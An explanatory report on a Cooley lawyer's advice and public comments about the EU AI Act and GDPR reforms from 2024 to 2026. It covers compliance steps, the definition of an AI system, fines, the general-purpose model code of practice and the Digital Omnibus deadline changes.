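The package would also weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026). Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work.

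The narrower definition now looks unlikely to become law. A draft from the member states had dropped it by 20 February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. On 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the present definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Marina Kaljurand, who is helping to draft the Parliament's position, also thinks the definition should stay as it is, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026).

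Companies may still get some of what they wanted. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, explains that the Council's pseudonymisation rules are meant to make AI training easier. The Council would also let companies train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, another part of the Commission's proposal would require companies to report only high-risk breaches to the authorities.

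Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The Parliament can start negotiating the final text with the Council only after that. Until a new law applies, companies must follow the existing definition.

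## Advice and public comment on the EU AI Act, 2024–2026

Van Eecke was publicly advising companies on the AI Act before the EU adopted it. In *The Brussels Effect*, a short Cooley video from January 2024, he explained how the coming law might bind companies that develop, sell or use AI, wherever they are based. Pro Bono Net also lists him as a speaker at an online session on American, European and British AI rules, apparently run by Cooley, on 10 January 2024.

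In March 2024 he commented for Law.com International on the risks that recent EU laws pose for technology companies. Cooley's *From DMA to AI Act* names seven of these laws, including the AI Act. On 13 June 2024 he took part in a 40-minute conference session on AI, data ownership and intellectual property. He returned in May 2025 for a session on how AI rules fit with data-protection law, according to the conference programme. He added AI to his existing practice, and much of his audience already knew him from his work on the GDPR.

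He also belongs to Cooley's AI Task Force, a group of lawyers from different practices who help clients with AI. According to Cooley, he advised a European financial company that wanted to give its customers an AI-based personal assistant.

### How the Act works

The Act is a Regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations start in stages. Most of them depend on how an AI system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The rest, including spam filters, have few or no new obligations.

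A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. GPT-4 is such a model, while ChatGPT is an AI system built on one.

The highest fine, for prohibited practices, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of turnover (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

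### The six steps in the webinar slides

Cooley ran three webinars in 2025, called "AI Talks", timed around the Act's first deadlines. Cooley's *AI Talks* (2025) describes the intended audience as founders, company lawyers and compliance staff. The first session, on 30 January, covered the bans and staff-training requirements that took effect three days later. Van Eecke presented the second, on 30 April, with Bartholomäus Regenhardt, an associate in the Brussels office. Regenhardt presented the third, on 31 July, with Enrique Gallego Capdevila.

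The April slides contain the fullest account of Van Eecke's approach. Van Eecke and Regenhardt, in *Understanding the EU AI Act*, end with six things for a company to do:

1. Check whether the Act covers it. A company outside the EU is in scope if it puts an AI system on the EU market, or if people in the EU use the system's output.
2. Decide whether its product is an AI system or a general-purpose model, because the obligations differ.
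3. Work out its role. A provider develops the system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes.
4. Look for prohibited practices.
5. Train its staff and anyone else who works with AI on its behalf.
6. Consider which of its compliance documents legal privilege protects.

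Cooley recommends consulting counsel on compliance strategy because regulators have wide powers to demand documents, including risk assessments, and privilege protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure. This is sound advice, though it also brings work to law firms.

The list omits the question of whether a system is high-risk, although a flowchart elsewhere in the slides includes it. The omission was defensible in April 2025, when the bans already applied and the high-risk rules were more than a year away. A company using the list today would need to add the question.

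### What counts as an AI system

According to the slides, companies often struggled with the second step because they did not know whether their software was AI in the legal sense. The Act's definition has seven elements:

1. The system runs on machines.
2. Its designers meant it to operate with some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has objectives, which can be explicit or implicit.
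5. It infers something from the input it receives.
6. What it infers is how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. Those outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The third element is optional, since the definition says only that a system "may" adapt. Inference is usually the decisive element. For example, the Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude a chess program that evaluates positions with fixed rules, because it does not learn from data. They also exclude software that always forecasts a share price as its historical average. Like other Commission guidance, they do not bind the courts.

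Below these exclusions, the slides include the question "'AI washing' risk?" without answering it. Cooley's summary of the webinar, which the firm produced from the transcript with the help of AI and a lawyer reviewed, defines AI washing as labelling a product as AI for marketing purposes when it may not be. If a company sells a simple scheduling tool as "AI-powered", the label does not bring the tool under the Act, but customers may ask for compliance documents the company never needed. Removing the label from a product that does meet the Act's definition would not exempt it.

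### An invented example

Suppose a clothing retailer in Chicago has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and several shops in Belgium. It wants to buy software that scores each applicant's enthusiasm from their face and voice in video interviews.

The Act applies to the retailer despite its American head office, because it would use the scores to fill jobs in Belgium. The software is an AI system, since it infers a score from the video and the score influences who gets hired. It is not a general-purpose model, even if its developer built it on one. The developer is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer commissioned its own version and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

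The project fails at the fourth step because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and according to the slides this includes recruitment. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, such as measuring the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery, but it would not cover interviews for a shop job.

The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as facial images, so the ban would not cover software that guessed an applicant's mood from a written cover letter. Such software would probably still be high-risk, because the Act puts recruitment tools in that category.

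The last two steps still matter. A trained recruiter might have spotted the problem before anyone signed a contract. The retailer should also ask a lawyer early on which of its internal notes about the software a regulator could demand to see.

If the retailer used the software anyway, it could be fined up to €140 million, because the maximum is €35 million or 7% of €2 billion, whichever is higher. The GDPR's 4% ceiling would be €80 million. An authority could impose much less in either case.

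The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but the chapter on fines did not apply until 2 August, which was also the deadline for member states to designate their authorities. No authority could therefore have fined the retailer under the Act in April 2025. Van Eecke and Regenhardt warned companies not to treat this as a grace period. In the Commission's view the bans had direct effect, so a rejected applicant could already have asked a national court for an interim injunction. The slides left open whether anyone could ever be fined for failing to train staff.

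### Fine-tuning and the code of practice

Few companies train a general-purpose model from scratch, but many fine-tune one, which means training an existing model further on their own data, such as a bank's customer correspondence. According to the April slides, such a company "may become" the provider of a new model. Its obligations as a model provider would then cover only the modification, so it could add a description of its changes to the original developer's documentation. It would have to follow the rules on AI systems either way.

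In April the bank could not have known how much fine-tuning would make it a provider. The Commission set out a test in guidelines published in July 2025. *Understanding the EU AI Act* (Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt, 2025), the slides for the third webinar, explains that a company becomes a provider only if its modification takes more than a third as many calculations as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the bank would need more than 10²⁴ of its own, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

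If the bank cannot find out *C*, it uses a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model carries "systemic risk", meaning it could cause harm across society. These figures come from other thresholds in the guidelines. A model that generates text, for instance, is likely to be general-purpose above 10²³ calculations, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. The July slides wrongly give the unit as calculations per second. The thresholds refer to the total number of calculations used in training.

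Companies that do provide general-purpose models must document them for the AI Office and for the businesses that build on them. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the models. Independent experts drafted the code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these obligations, with contributions from nearly a thousand participants. Under the draft that Van Eecke and Regenhardt presented, signatories would fill in a standard documentation form and keep old versions for ten years. Their web crawlers would have to respect paywalls and copyright holders' opt-outs, and avoid piracy sites. Providers of models with systemic risk would make further safety commitments.

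Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, but the AI Office may take it into account when it monitors the company or sets a fine.

The first two drafts of the code appeared in November and December 2024. The slides misdate them to November 2023 and February 2024, before the EU had adopted the Act. The third draft followed in March 2025 and was criticised from opposite directions. According to Fortune (2025), several EU lawmakers complained that it presented mandatory tests, such as those for large-scale discrimination, as "entirely voluntary". The code then missed its deadline of 2 May, which Cooley's summary of the webinar attributed to resistance from large American technology companies and pressure from the US government.

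In February, two days after the first bans took effect, the Financial Times quoted Van Eecke as saying there was "definitely a worry in Brussels" that President Trump would push the EU to spare American companies red tape and fines. PYMNTS's *EU Readies New AI Restrictions Despite Trump Pushback* repeats the comment.

That same month the Commission decided to drop the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI products. Gülen (2025) reported in *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* that EU officials denied giving in to Washington, and that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the aim was to cut bureaucracy. Contrary to the April slides, the proposal dates from September 2022, not August, and in February 2025 the Commission had only listed it for withdrawal. The July slides correct the second point and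 give a different reason, the lack of agreement on a text.

The final code came out on 10 July 2025. According to Uuk, more than twenty companies have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies, and can expect closer scrutiny.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

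High-risk systems were meant to come under the Act's full requirements from August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what a requirement such as adequate human oversight means in practice. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

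The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to postpone these rules. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames the delays to both the standards and the national authorities for making compliance harder than expected. The main dates are now as follows:

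| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for new general-purpose models; most rules on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes; Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from older systems |
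| 2 August 2027 | Obligations for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III), postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I), postponed from August 2027 |

The April 2025 slides mistakenly put regulated products in Annex III. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and education, while Annex I lists the laws on products such as toys and medical devices. The high-risk rules now start to apply on different dates for the two annexes, eight months apart. If the Chicago retailer dropped emotion recognition and bought ordinary software to sort CVs, Annex III would cover that software and the rules would apply from December 2027.

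Van Eecke and Regenhardt wrote a guide to the omnibus for Cooley's blog. They tell companies not to "stand down on compliance planning", since the bans and several other rules already apply. The guide is mostly clear, but its table presents August 2030 as a new deadline for high-risk systems used by public authorities. The 2025 slides had already given that date for systems on the market before the rules began.

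The guide's account of AI literacy is also a little loose. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the guide, the duty is now for the Commission and the member states to "support and facilitate" companies' efforts, though the substance remains. This is close to an earlier draft, in a Council of the EU document, that would have placed the duty on governments and the Commission. The final law still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although they no longer have to guarantee a particular level. A company that cancelled its training because of the omnibus would therefore be making a mistake.

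Other lawyers wanted the EU to go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and argues that the EU has only delayed the problem. That is too harsh on the omnibus as a whole, which added a ban, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and took AI in machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules. But Raposo is largely right about companies that make recruitment software, because their requirements are much the same and only start later. The extra time will help only if the standards are ready, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published just one, on quality management.

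### "A messy piece of legislation"

The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, six days after the omnibus. In an interview that month for Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*, Van Eecke called the Act "a messy piece of legislation". He also said that ordinary users might now become aware of it, because they would see notices on AI-generated content. Until then the Act had mostly meant training courses and internal reviews, which the public never sees.

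Axios does not report what he found messy. The webinar material suggests likely reasons, including the Act's 68 definitions, its staggered dates and its division of enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office. The omnibus had also changed several deadlines less than a week before one of them was due.

He was speaking as counsel to companies that the Act regulates, and his team's clients include Meta and ByteDance. Such clients would generally prefer lighter and simpler rules, though law firms earn money from rules that clients need help to follow. Neither interest makes the remark wrong, and the errors in his own slides tend to support it.

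Amy Worley, data protection officer at the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, was more positive in the same article. She argued that companies need a standard because the technology is moving so fast, and that the Act at least provides one. She also said that the notices it requires have already spread, and that watermarking AI output can help a company defend itself in court. Anthropic, for example, has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with the Act. Worley and Van Eecke do not necessarily disagree, since a messy law can still serve as a standard, although companies will differ more in how they follow it if it is unclear.

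Uuk defends the Act on other grounds, answering critics who often say that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made the law obsolete before it was finished. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated only the uses of AI, which left a gap for models that can serve thousands of uses at once. The member states started discussing that gap in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Parliament proposed specific rules for such models in June 2023, and the final deal in December included them. Leaving the details to a code of practice also lets the EU update them without reopening the law.

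This history rebuts the charge that the legislators failed to react, but it does not show that the resulting Act is easy to follow. Adding rules for models to the original rules for uses probably made it messier. Uuk also has a stake as head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the rules on general-purpose models. Uuk accepts that the effectiveness of these rules depends on enforcement. When Axios published its article, the AI Office had not taken action against any company for misconduct.
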